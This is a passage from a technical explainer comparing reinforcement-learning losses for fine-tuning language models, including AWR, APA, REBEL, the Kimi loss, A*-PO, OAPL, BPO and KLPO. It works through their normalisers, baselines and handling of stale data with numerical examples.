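where $C(s)$ does not depend on the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues list three changes that turn this into AWR's loss:

- The previous policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, replaces the initial one. The sum is then an average over the policy that generated the batch, so the sampled tokens can stand in for it.
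- The loss averages over all the states that the sampling policy visits, instead of treating one state.
- $Z(s)$ becomes 1.

The result, for a batch of $N$ tokens, is

$$L_{\text{AWR}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a)} e^{\hat A(s,a)/\lambda}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

This is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, with a weight on each token.

The first change is an approximation only from the standpoint of RLHF. Peng and colleagues constrained the policy to stay near the sampling policy from the outset, and their algorithm starts from a random policy, which there is no reason to preserve. The third change was an oversight. In a commentary, the German AI organisation appliedAI points out that $Z$ is dropped from the original equations without explanation, and reports that Peng and colleagues privately acknowledged the mistake.

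The mistake does little harm in AWR. At each state, the loss equals $Z(s)$ times the cross-entropy between the normalised target and the model, so $Z(s)$ changes how much the state counts but not which policy is best there. For example, with λ = 0.1 and two equally likely tokens, a state where the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 counts 66 times as much as one where they are 0.05 and −0.05. A model that cannot fit every state will favour those like the first, where the advantages are further apart.

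Replacing the initial policy matters more, because the target then moves with each round. Suppose a token has an initial probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 0.05, with λ = 0.1. If the alternatives are all equally good, each is about 0.056 worse than this token, and an exact fit raises the token's probability to 16.2%. The next round of AWR starts from 16.2% and multiplies the odds by the same factor of 1.74. The token reaches 64% after five rounds and 97% after ten, although it is still only slightly better than the alternatives. A target built from the initial policy would stay at 16.2%. This is the compounding described earlier for penalties measured from the previous policy, and Zhu and colleagues blame it for the instability in their AWR runs.

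The exponential weights are another likely cause. Suppose a batch contains four tokens with advantages of 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. At λ = 0.1 their weights are 148, 2.7, 0.14 and 0.02, so the first token supplies 98% of the total weight, compared with 39% at λ = 1. Sakhi and colleagues warn that weighted likelihood with sharp exponential weights can collapse onto the few high-weight samples in a batch. Peng and colleagues capped the weights because large ones could make gradients explode. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, AWR's loss exploded at λ = 0.1, so they used λ = 1.

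Noise in the advantages makes this worse, because overestimating an advantage raises the exponential weight more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average weight at λ = 0.1 is 1.65 times what it should be. Tokens whose advantages are harder to estimate therefore get more weight on average, even if their true advantages are no higher.

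A third difference from the original algorithm is that AWR trains mostly on older data. Peng and colleagues kept the 50,000 most recent samples and added about 2,000 per round. Keeping old samples makes the sampling distribution, and therefore the target, change more slowly. Training only on fresh samples made AWR less stable and noticeably worse, perhaps because it overfitted the smaller dataset. With the stored samples, AWR's final returns were higher than PPO's on all six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of benchmarks. On a simulated four-legged robot, for example, AWR scored 5,067, PPO 1,161 and reward-weighted regression 181.

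Zhu and colleagues used only fresh samples, and appliedAI finds AWR's poor performance in that setting unsurprising. The language-model experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the moving target from the effect of discarding old data.

### APA: squared error on log-probabilities

APA keeps the initial policy in the target and changes how the loss measures distance from it. In place of a KL divergence, Zhu and colleagues use the squared difference between the two log-probabilities:

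$$\big(\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi^*(a \mid s)\big)^2 = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s)} - \frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda} + \log Z(s)\right)^2.$$

Setting $Z(s)$ to 1 and averaging over the batch gives the APA loss:

$$L_{\text{APA}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a)} \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s)} - \frac{\hat A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)^2.$$

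The loss is zero for a token when its log-ratio to the initial policy equals its advantage divided by λ. The token from the AWR example should therefore reach a probability of $0.10 \times e^{0.5}$, or about 16.5%, slightly above the exact 16.2% because the loss leaves out the normaliser. Zhu and colleagues prove that minimising the loss recovers the target, under assumptions that a later section examines.

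The sampling policy determines which tokens are in the batch, and the value network estimates that policy's advantages, but the policy does not appear in the formula because no importance ratio multiplies the loss. Zhang proves that a squared-error loss with the correct normaliser has the same minimum for any sampling distribution that covers every possible token, provided the model can represent the target. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this makes APA more sample-efficient. AWR and PPO both need a finite sample to represent the sampling policy well, whereas APA mainly needs the sample to include the tokens that matter.

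One round of training goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** The current policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. **Score.** The reward model scores each finished response. The reward needs no KL penalty, because the target already accounts for it.
3. **Estimate advantages.** Generalised advantage estimation turns the score and the value network's predictions into an advantage for each token.
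4. **Fit the value network.** Its loss is the squared error between its new prediction and the old prediction plus the estimated advantage.
5. **Take gradient steps on the policy.** These reduce the APA loss on the sampled tokens. The next round then starts from the updated policy, while $\pi_{\text{init}}$ stays as it was.

Zhu and colleagues add the value network's loss, weighted by $\eta$, to the APA loss, so steps 4 and 5 happen together. The value network is a separate model, not an extra output on the policy.

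APA uses the same four networks as PPO, so it saves no memory. The code that Zhu and colleagues released, built on the RLHF library trlX, puts the initial policy, the reward model and the value network on three different GPUs. APA removes PPO's clip ranges and the coefficients of its adaptive KL controller, which changes λ during a run. The main setting left to tune is λ, although the learning rate, $\eta$ and the decay in advantage estimation still need values.

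| Training data | Model | λ | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Pythia, 125 million parameters | 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Pythia, 1 billion | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Pythia, 6 billion | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Dolly, 7 billion | 1 | trlX default | trlX default |
| Answers from StackExchange | LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 |
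| Summaries of Reddit posts | 2.7 and 6 billion | 0.1 | trlX default | trlX default |

In the Pythia runs, each round generated 64 responses of up to 128 tokens and made two passes over them. Training changed only the last two layers and lasted 20,000 steps. The StackExchange run used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and accumulated gradients over eight batches before each update.

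The Dolly model needed λ = 1 to stabilise training and keep the policy closer to its starting point, so the default of 0.1 doesn't suit every model. A new model needs at least a short test of several values.

AWR's λ of 1 is not comparable with APA's 0.1, because AWR measures distance from the previous policy and its changes compound over rounds. If each of the 20,000 steps was one gradient step, the smallest Pythia model went through 1,250 rounds. No round would have fitted its target fully, but that many rounds would have been enough for the changes to add up.

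### What each loss does to a token that has gone too far

All three losses multiply the gradient of a token's log-probability by a coefficient. A positive coefficient makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The table gives the coefficient at four current probabilities for the same token as before, with an initial probability of 0.10, an advantage of 0.05 and λ = 0.1.

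| Loss | Coefficient | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.165 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, batch sampled at 0.10 | $\rho\hat A$, or 0 when the clip is active | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, new batch | $\hat A$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| AWR | $e^{\hat A/\lambda}$ | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| APA | $2\big(\hat A/\lambda - \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{init}})\big)$ | 2.39 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.83 |

The learning rate and the optimiser absorb differences in overall scale, so the signs matter more than the sizes. At 0.25, the token's log-ratio is 0.92, well above the target of 0.5. APA therefore lowers the token's probability even though its advantage is positive. Like the restoring force of a spring, this correction grows with the distance from the target.

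PPO's policy term has no such force. On the original batch, the token has passed the clip limit of 0.12, and clipping only removes the incentive to go further, as Schulman and colleagues explain. On a new batch, the ratio starts at 1 again and PPO pushes the token up.

The comparison takes 0.05 as the advantage in PPO's loss, but PPO for RLHF normally subtracts a KL penalty from the reward before estimating advantages. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for this token at probability 0.25 is 0.092. If the other tokens' probabilities have shrunk in proportion, the average penalty at that state is 0.009, so the token's advantage falls from 0.05 to about −0.03. PPO would then lower the token's probability too. However, PPO's pull toward the initial policy comes through the reward, so it depends on the value network's predictions and does not change until the next batch. APA computes this pull directly from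 the log-probabilities at every gradient step.

The two are similar despite their different formulas. Zhang shows that the gradient of a squared-error loss is the gradient of the penalised objective with the importance ratio removed. Zhang measures distance from the sampling policy, but the algebra is the same for the initial policy. The ratio is 1 at the first gradient step on a new batch, so APA's average first step points in the same direction as an exact policy gradient with a KL penalty. Any benefit over such a gradient must come from later steps or from less noise. The Pythia runs had many later steps, since two passes over 64 responses make 16 steps at a batch size of 8 and 128 steps at a batch size of 1.

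Expanding the square, as Sakhi and colleagues do for whole responses, separates the two forces. With $\ell$ as the log-ratio, minimising APA's loss for a token is equivalent to maximising

$$\hat A\,\ell - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\ell^2.$$

A plain policy gradient uses the first term. The second penalises movement in either direction, so APA also limits how far the probabilities of tokens with negative advantages fall. If the token's advantage were −0.05, its target probability would be 0.061. APA would lower the probability from 0.10 but raise it from anything below 0.061. AWR would raise it from any value, with a weight of 0.61, because AWR's weights are always positive.

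AWR can lower a token's probability only by raising the probabilities of other tokens at the same state. On average these changes balance, and each round of AWR stops at its own target. But in language-model training the state is the whole text so far, and after the first few tokens of a response a batch rarely contains the same text twice. When a state has only one sample, AWR's loss there is lowest when that token has a probability of 1, whatever its advantage. APA's loss for the same sample is lowest at a probability of 0.165. In practice, AWR doesn't push the probability all the way to 1, because similar states share weights and training stops early.

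APA's restoring force acts only on tokens that appear in the batch, so a token whose probability has fallen to one in a million will almost never benefit from it. The force also pulls towards a target that depends on the estimated advantage, and dividing by λ = 0.1 multiplies any error in that estimate by ten. For a token with an initial probability of 0.1, if the value network's errors turn an advantage of 0.05 into 0.15, the target probability rises from 0.165 to 0.448. Random errors average out because the advantage enters the gradient linearly, but a systematic error shifts the target permanently.

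### The argument for setting the normaliser to 1

Computing $Z(s)$ exactly would require the advantage of every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 at each state, while the batch contains only the one that the policy chose. Zhu and colleagues argue that $Z(s)$ is close to 1 anyway. It is an average over the initial policy, and for small $A/\lambda$ the exponential is nearly linear:

$$Z(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{init}}}\big[e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}\big] \approx 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{init}}}\big[A(s,a)\big].$$

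A policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions. The advantages here are the sampling policy's, so the last term is close to zero if that policy is still close to the initial policy.

The argument therefore relies on the assumptions that advantages are small compared with λ and that the policy has not moved far from the initial policy. In the token example, both hold well enough at the start, where $Z$ is 1.016. Once the policy has raised the token's probability to 0.25, $Z$ is 0.935, because the advantages no longer average to zero under the initial policy. The first assumption would fail much more badly if the token's advantage were 0.5 instead of 0.05, which would make $Z$ about 15.

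Zhu and colleagues state the first assumption in a weaker form, requiring only that $A/\lambda$ be small compared with the logarithm of the initial probability, which is not enough to justify the expansion. For a token with an initial probability of 0.1%, the log-probability is −6.9, so an $A/\lambda$ of 2 would count as fairly small, yet $e^2$ is 7.4 and the linear approximation gives 3. They add that λ can be set to make $A/\lambda$ small, but a larger λ also moves the target closer to the initial policy, so the policy improves less.

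They also observe that the loss falls very slowly at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, which suggests that the policy changes slowly. This supports the second assumption but not the first, since the size of the advantages does not depend on how fast the policy changes. In its commentary, appliedAI also doubts the approximations, noting that 0.1 is not a particularly large divisor, and concludes that the real justification is that the algorithm works.

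### Direct Advantage Regression

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, returned to weighted likelihood but put the initial policy back into the target. Their objective subtracts two penalties from the expected advantage: $\lambda_1$ times the KL divergence from the initial policy and $\lambda_2$ times the divergence from the sampling policy. With $w = \lambda_1/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, the target is

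$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{init}}(y)^{\,w}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y)^{\,1-w}\;e^{A(y)/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}.$$

The method treats the whole response $y$ as one action. Its advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of $K$ responses to the same prompt, so there is no value network. Because the samples come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, dividing the target by $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives the weight for each response, and the loss is

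$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{w} e^{A(y_i)/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i).$$

The first factor discounts responses that have already become more likely than they were under the initial policy, and the second is AWR's weight. If the log-ratio of a response has grown to 10 nats, the discount multiplies its weight by 0.37 at $w = 0.1$ and by 0.018 at $w = 0.4$. In principle, the discount stops AWR's drift, because a policy trained with both penalties converges to the target for $\lambda_1$ alone.

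In practice, He and colleagues normalise the advantages across the batch and cap each weight at 20. Their main runs used four responses per prompt, $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 0.05$ and $w = 0.1$. With these settings, a response one standard deviation above average has a weight of $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million, before the discount and the cap. Without a discount, responses more than 0.15 standard deviations above average all get the full weight of 20, and those more than 0.15 below get less than 0.05. The capped method then comes close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the better responses.

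The cap also removes most of the discount's effect. For a response one standard deviation above average, the log-ratio would have to reach about 170 nats before the discount brought the response's weight below 20. At $w = 0.8$, about 21 nats would be enough. This fits He and colleagues' finding that raising $w$ kept the policy closer to the initial one and made responses shorter. They recommend a higher $w$ when the initial policy is already close to the desired one, and a higher $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ when the reward model is unreliable.

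Like AWR, the method only raises the probability of a sampled response. The discount can shrink a weight but cannot make it negative, and it stays the same through all four gradient updates on a batch. If the first update raises a response's probability past its target, the other three raise it further.

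## Losses on whole responses that need no value network

APA needs a value network to divide one score among several hundred tokens. Most later losses, including Direct Advantage Regression, treat the whole response as a single action. The reward model or checker already scores whole responses, so nothing has to be predicted for unfinished text. This eliminates a network as large as the policy and the prediction errors that made PPO collapse in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

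*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese lab Moonshot, hypothesises that dropping the value network helps exploration. Even a perfect value network would penalise a mistaken step when a correct one was available, yet a model that makes the mistake and then corrects it has learned something useful. The argument is weaker than it looks, because with a plain policy gradient, dropping the value network adds noise without changing the average update. When the whole response gets the credit, the mistaken step is reinforced in responses that recover and discouraged in those that don't, and on average the net effect equals the step's advantage.

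### Why the normaliser matters again

Let $\ell_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a whole response, which is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Taking logarithms of the target policy gives, for every response,

$$\lambda\,\ell^*(y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The losses in this family fit that equation by least squares:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x) - \lambda\,\ell_\theta(y)\big)^2\Big],$$

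where the baseline $b(x)$ stands in for $\lambda \log Z(x)$. This quantity is also the highest penalised reward that any policy can reach on the prompt, so some papers call it the optimal value and write $V^*(x)$.

Setting $Z$ to 1 is no longer reasonable. In APA, that approximation relied on advantages averaging to zero and being small compared with λ, and rewards usually meet neither condition. If half of the reference policy's responses earn 1 and the other half earn 0, $Z$ is 1.86 at λ = 1 and about 11,000 at λ = 0.1. $Z$ also varies by prompt because it depends on how often the reference policy succeeds.

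The effect of an error in the baseline $b$ depends on which policy generated the responses. The loss pushes each response's log-probability by an amount proportional to $r - b - \lambda\ell_\theta$. If the responses come from the current policy, adding a constant to every push has no effect on average, so the error only adds noise. If they come from an older policy, Zhang shows that the constant biases the gradient. A baseline that is too low then pulls the policy back towards the one that generated the data, while one that is too high pushes it away from every response in the batch, including the good ones.

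### REBEL: subtracting a second response

The normaliser is the same for all responses to a prompt, so subtracting one response's equation from another's removes it. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, built a loss on this. Each round draws a response $y$ from the current policy and a second response $y'$ from either the same policy or a fixed dataset, then minimises

$$L_{\text{REBEL}}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y,y')} \Big(\lambda\big[\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_\theta(y')\big] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2.$$

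The reference policy in $\ell_\theta$ is the policy at the start of the round, so it changes from round to round. Gao and colleagues write $1/\eta$ where the formula has λ. They tested the method with learned reward models on summarisation and general chat, so it is one of the few losses in this family with direct evidence from RLHF.

The loss fixes only the gap between two log-ratios. With rewards of 1 and 0 and λ = 0.1, the gap should be 10. Log-ratios of 5 and −5 satisfy this, but so do −1 and −11, where the better response has also become less likely. Only the requirement that probabilities sum to one determines the individual log-ratios, and the loss on a single pair barely enforces it.

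Pairing also uses more memory, because each update uses both responses. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* that REBEL used up to 74% of GPU memory on a model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 50% for GRPO. REBEL ran out of memory when they raised the context length to 16,384 tokens.

### Kimi k1.5 and K2: the group's mean reward

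Moonshot's loss keeps the responses separate and estimates the baseline from a group. The derivation in *Kimi k1.5* starts from the exact equation, with the current policy as the reference, and gives an estimate of $\lambda \log Z$ from the sampled rewards. It then notes that the plain mean of those rewards works well in practice. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) adopts the same algorithm and states the loss with the mean in place:

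$$L_{\text{Kimi}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_i)\big)^2\right].$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the mean reward of the $K$ responses, all drawn from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The reports write τ for λ.

The reference policy in $\ell_\theta$ is the sampling policy, not the initial one. After each iteration the updated policy becomes the new reference, and k1.5 also resets the optimiser because the objective has changed. The loss therefore doesn't keep the policy near its starting point, and small steps can compound. K2 adds a loss on hand-picked, high-quality examples to limit forgetting. This restrains drift somewhat, but it measures how well the policy imitates those examples, not how far it has moved from the initial policy.

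K2's training also sets a token budget for each type of task, and responses that exceed it are cut off and penalised. The sampling temperature starts high, to produce varied responses, and falls during training. Moonshot applied the algorithm to creative writing and open-ended questions too, which have no exact checkers. For these tasks, the model ranked its own responses in pairs against written criteria, and the rankings supplied the reward. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to delegate work to sub-agents. Training updates only the coordinating model, while the sub-agents stay frozen and the objective excludes their output.

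The mean is justified because $\lambda \log Z$ approaches the expected reward as λ grows, but the two can differ greatly when λ is small.

### One group under two baselines

The direct estimate of $\lambda \log Z$ is a log-mean-exp over the group:

$$\hat b(x) = \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r(x,y_i)/\lambda}\right).$$

It lies between the mean reward and the highest reward in the group, approaching the mean when λ is large and the highest when λ is small. The table applies both baselines to four responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The last two columns show the factor by which each response's probability should change relative to the reference policy.

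| λ | Baseline | Value | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Factor if correct | Factor if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 1 | Log-mean-exp | 0.620 | 0.380 | −0.620 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | Mean | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 148 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1 | Log-mean-exp | 0.931 | 0.069 | −0.931 | 2.00 | 0.00009 |

If the group is representative, the reference policy is right half the time, so the total probability of correct responses can at most double. The log-mean-exp targets stay within this limit, but the mean baseline at λ = 0.1 sets a target of 148 times the original probability for each correct response. The policy could reach that target for the two correct responses in this group, because any one long response starts out extremely improbable, but not for every correct response. Training with the mean baseline therefore ends in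 a compromise between its targets. The next section gives the exact form of that compromise.

The mean is the safer choice. It is never higher than the log-mean-exp, so on stale data its error pulls the policy towards the sampling policy rather than away from the batch.

When all rewards in a group are equal, both baselines equal that reward, so every advantage is zero. GRPO's policy term then has no gradient, but the squared loss still contains $\lambda^2\ell_\theta^2$, which pulls the policy back towards the reference.

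With a learned reward model, one bad score can determine the update for the whole prompt when the baseline is the log-mean-exp, a weakness that does not show up with exact checkers. If the fourth response exploited a flaw in the reward model and scored 3, the baseline at λ = 0.1 would jump to 2.86, and the two good responses would each get an advantage of −1.86, compared with −0.25 if the baseline were the mean. The estimator is only reproducing the reward model's mistake, since the exact target also favours the overrated response to that extent.

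### A*-PO: estimating the baseline before training

If the reference policy never changes, neither does $\lambda \log Z(x)$, so it needs estimating only once. The method that Brantley and colleagues propose, A*-PO, has two stages:

1. Draw eight responses to every training prompt from the initial policy, score them and store their log-mean-exp. This needs no gradients and runs in parallel on fast inference software.
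2. Train on one fresh response per prompt, minimising the squared loss with the stored baseline and the initial policy as the reference.

PPO and GRPO compare rewards with the value of the current policy, which changes throughout training and has to be re-estimated each time. A*-PO has no clipping and no explicit limit on the change from one update to the next. It restrains only the distance from the initial policy, so it avoids the drift that can build up with a moving reference.

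The method is weakest on prompts that the initial policy rarely solves. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts fail. The stored baseline is then 0, although the true value at λ = 0.1 is 0.77. Brantley and colleagues prove that the baseline's bias shrinks quickly with more samples, provided the chance of success stays above some minimum. They also allow dropping prompts on which all eight attempts fail. That filter would remove 92% of the prompts with a 1% success rate, which may be where the policy has the most left to learn.

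An error in the stored baseline does limited damage, because the second stage trains on fresh responses, where the baseline mainly affects noise.

### OAPL: log-mean-exp on stale responses

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use nearly the same loss on old data. Their method is called OAPL, for optimal advantage-based policy optimisation with a lagged inference policy. The inference engine, the software that generates responses, keeps a fixed copy of the policy while the trainer updates its own. OAPL computes the log-mean-exp over each group of eight responses and minimises

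$$L_{\text{OAPL}}(\theta) = \sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_i) - \big[r(x,y_i) - \hat b(x)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The log-ratio $\ell_\theta$ again measures change from the sampling policy, using the probabilities that the inference engine recorded. After a set number of updates, the engine receives the trainer's weights, the trainer deletes the stored responses, and the cycle repeats. Deleting the responses ensures that each baseline comes from a single sampling policy. The method does not penalize distance from the initial policy.

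The published derivations of A*-PO and OAPL use one λ, but the implementations use two. A*-PO computes the baseline with λ = 0.5 and OAPL with λ = 1, and both set λ = 0.001 in the squared loss. Using 0.001 in the baseline as well would work badly, because training would consist almost entirely of lowering the probability of wrong responses. In the group of four, the log-mean-exp would be 0.9993, so correct responses would get an advantage of 0.0007 and wrong ones −0.9993. With λ = 1 in the baseline, the advantages are a more balanced 0.380 and −0.620.

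Dividing these advantages by 0.001 gives target log-ratios of 380 and −620. Over a response of 10,000 tokens, 380 is 0.038 per token, enough to move a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.52. The policy could reach a log-ratio of 380 for a few memorised responses, but not for correct responses in general. The λ in the squared loss therefore constrains the policy only weakly, and the number of updates between synchronisations probably does more to limit how far the policy moves in each round. Sakhi and colleagues argue that the second coefficient works because it makes training converge to a more cautious policy.

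### BPO and KLPO: a mean plus a KL term

The squared loss also contains its own estimate of the normaliser. For a fixed policy, the baseline that makes the loss as small as possible is the average of $r - \lambda\ell_\theta$ over the sampling policy's responses. The average of $-\ell_\theta$ is a KL divergence, so

$$b_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[r(x,y)] + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

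Zhang proves that this equals $\lambda \log Z$ once the policy reaches the target. In the group of four at λ = 0.1, the target log-ratios are 0.693 for the correct responses and −9.307 for the wrong ones. These average −4.307 over the group. Adding 0.1 × 4.307 to the mean reward of 0.5 gives 0.931, which matches the log-mean-exp value in the table.

The formula also connects the earlier losses. Moonshot's baseline is only the first term, so it is correct at the start of an iteration, when the divergence is zero, but becomes less accurate as the policy changes. REBEL's loss over all pairs in a group is proportional to the squared loss with both terms estimated from that group.

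*Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to individual tokens earlier the same month. It starts from a token-level target like APA's, with the sampling policy as the reference. Computing each token's advantage usually requires a value network. But an advantage is the change in value from one token to the next, so adding up the advantages in a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the response's reward minus the prompt's value. In the three-token example used earlier to explain generalised advantage estimation, the changes of −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the initial prediction of 0.5.

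Adding up the token-level equations over a response gives the exact loss of Bellman policy optimisation (BPO), up to a positive weight for each prompt:

$$L_{\text{BPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \lambda\sum_{t}\big(\ell_{\theta,t} + \text{KL}_t\big)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\ell_{\theta,t}$ is the log-ratio of token $t$, $\text{KL}_t$ is the divergence $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ between the sampling and trained policies' next-token distributions at that point, and $V(x)$ is the sampling policy's expected reward on the prompt, which the group mean estimates. Song and colleagues prove that only the token-level target minimises this loss, even though the loss uses just one reward per response.

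The loss they actually train with is much further from a squared error. They replace the whole squared term's pull by its value at the start of the batch, which removes the force that brings a policy back when it has gone too far. They also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and approximate $\text{KL}_t$ by treating all tokens except the sampled one as a single alternative. The result has the form of GRPO's loss, with the importance ratio replaced by

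$$\omega_t = \frac{1 + \epsilon - \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{1 + \epsilon - \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.1,$$

capped at 3. Clipping works on $\omega_t$ too, and this reverses the bias of PPO's clip towards tokens that are already likely. With a clip range of 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token that starts at 0.01 can rise to about 0.19 before its gradient stops, where PPO would stop it at 0.012. A token that starts at 0.90 stops at 0.93, where PPO would never stop it. Any success of BPO in experiments is therefore evidence for this weighting more than for the exact loss.

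KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), Zhang's method from September 2026, keeps the squared-error form that BPO's practical loss gives up. Its token-level version needs only one response per prompt. For each token, the update follows the gradient of

$$-\big(r(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell_{\theta,t}\big)\left[\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{v}\pi_{\text{old}}(v \mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\right],$$

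with the first bracket held constant. The second bracket subtracts the average log-probability over the tokens that the sampling policy might have chosen, which makes a baseline unnecessary.

For example, suppose the sampling policy gave two tokens probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, and the trained policy now gives them 0.25 and 0.75. If every response earns a reward of 1, the reward provides no information about which token is better. An uncorrected policy gradient on the old data would still push the first token's logit down by 0.15 on average, back towards the sampling policy. With the subtraction, the reward pushes that logit by 0.90 when the first token is sampled and by −0.10 when the second is. Weighted by the sampling probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, these pushes cancel exactly.

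The cancellation holds only on average. A prompt that the model always solves produces no policy gradient under a group baseline, but under KLPO each response still produces a noisy gradient. The subtraction also needs the sampling policy's full next-token distribution at every position. Zhang's less demanding alternative is to draw at least one extra token at each position, independently of the response, and record its probability. This takes far less computation than sampling a second response, because the model doesn't have to generate anything after the extra token.

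The whole-response version of KLPO needs a group of responses. With a single response, the log-mean-exp equals that response's own reward, so the advantage is always zero. The case for KLPO is so far mathematical. It had no large-scale test when Zhang published it, and Zhang lists one as a next step.

| Method | Stand-in for the normaliser | Reference policy | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
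| REBEL | None, because it cancels | Policy at the start of the round | 2 |
| Kimi k1.5 and K2 | Group's mean reward | Sampling policy | A group |
| A*-PO | Stored log-mean-exp | Initial policy | 8 beforehand, then 1 per update |
| OAPL | Group's log-mean-exp | Sampling policy | 8 |
| BPO, exact loss | Mean reward and a KL term per token | Sampling policy | A group |
| KLPO, token version | KL term per token | Sampling policy | 1 |

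### Stale and asynchronous data

Generating long responses takes much of the time in a training run, so large systems run generation and training at the same time. The trainer therefore uses responses from an earlier checkpoint. Even with identical weights, the inference engine and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same text because they use different numerical routines. Ritter and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which sudden increases in this mismatch contributed to the collapse of GRPO runs.

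The textbook correction multiplies each response's gradient by its importance ratio, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose each token's log-ratio is 0.05 or −0.05 at random, which is well inside PPO's clip range. Over 10,000 tokens, the sum of the log-ratios has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$. The response's ratio is about 148 if this sum is one standard deviation above zero, 22,000 if it is two above, and 0.007 if it is one below. A few responses would dominate the batch for reasons unrelated to their quality.

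PPO and GRPO avoid the product by correcting each token separately, but this ignores how the probability of the preceding text has changed. Asynchronous versions of GRPO add another ratio to correct for differences between the trainer and the inference engine. To keep training stable, practitioners clip the ratios, which introduces bias; delete tokens or whole responses with extreme ratios, which loses data; or modify the inference engine to match the trainer more closely, which slows it down.

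A squared loss takes the logarithm of the same mismatch, scales it by λ, and subtracts it from the reward instead of multiplying the reward by it. A log-ratio of 5 lowers the coefficient $r - b - \lambda\ell_\theta$ by 0.5 at λ = 0.1 and by 0.005 at λ = 0.001, so no ratio needs clipping, even for long responses. The same term supplies the restoring force described for APA.

In mathematics training with OAPL, the inference engine received new weights every 50 updates, and training was also stable with a lag of 100 updates. The GRPO baseline used responses at most one iteration old. For programming, Ritter and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt, discarded prompts with no correct response, and trained on the rest for one pass of about 400 updates. They then generated a second dataset from 4,000 prompts and trained on it for four passes, so the whole run used only two versions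 of the sampling policy.

*KARL* (2026) applies OAPL to large mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. These models are especially prone to mismatch because the trainer and the inference engine may route a token to different parts. The project trained them stably without adding importance weights, deleting stale data or replaying the inference engine's routing choices in the trainer. It could also reuse one large batch of responses to compare several hyperparameter settings, which methods that need fresh data cannot do.

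Even with a squared loss, old data is less informative than new data. If the current policy has started making a new kind of mistake, responses from an older policy will not contain it, and training cannot correct it until the next synchronisation. Errors in the recorded probabilities shift the log-ratio directly, so the system must save the probabilities that the inference engine used, including the effect of temperature. Zhang adds that a batch may mix responses from several older policies only if the trainer compares each response with the version that produced it. Each version then implies its own target, and the trained policy ends up as a compromise between these targets that depends on the mix of versions.

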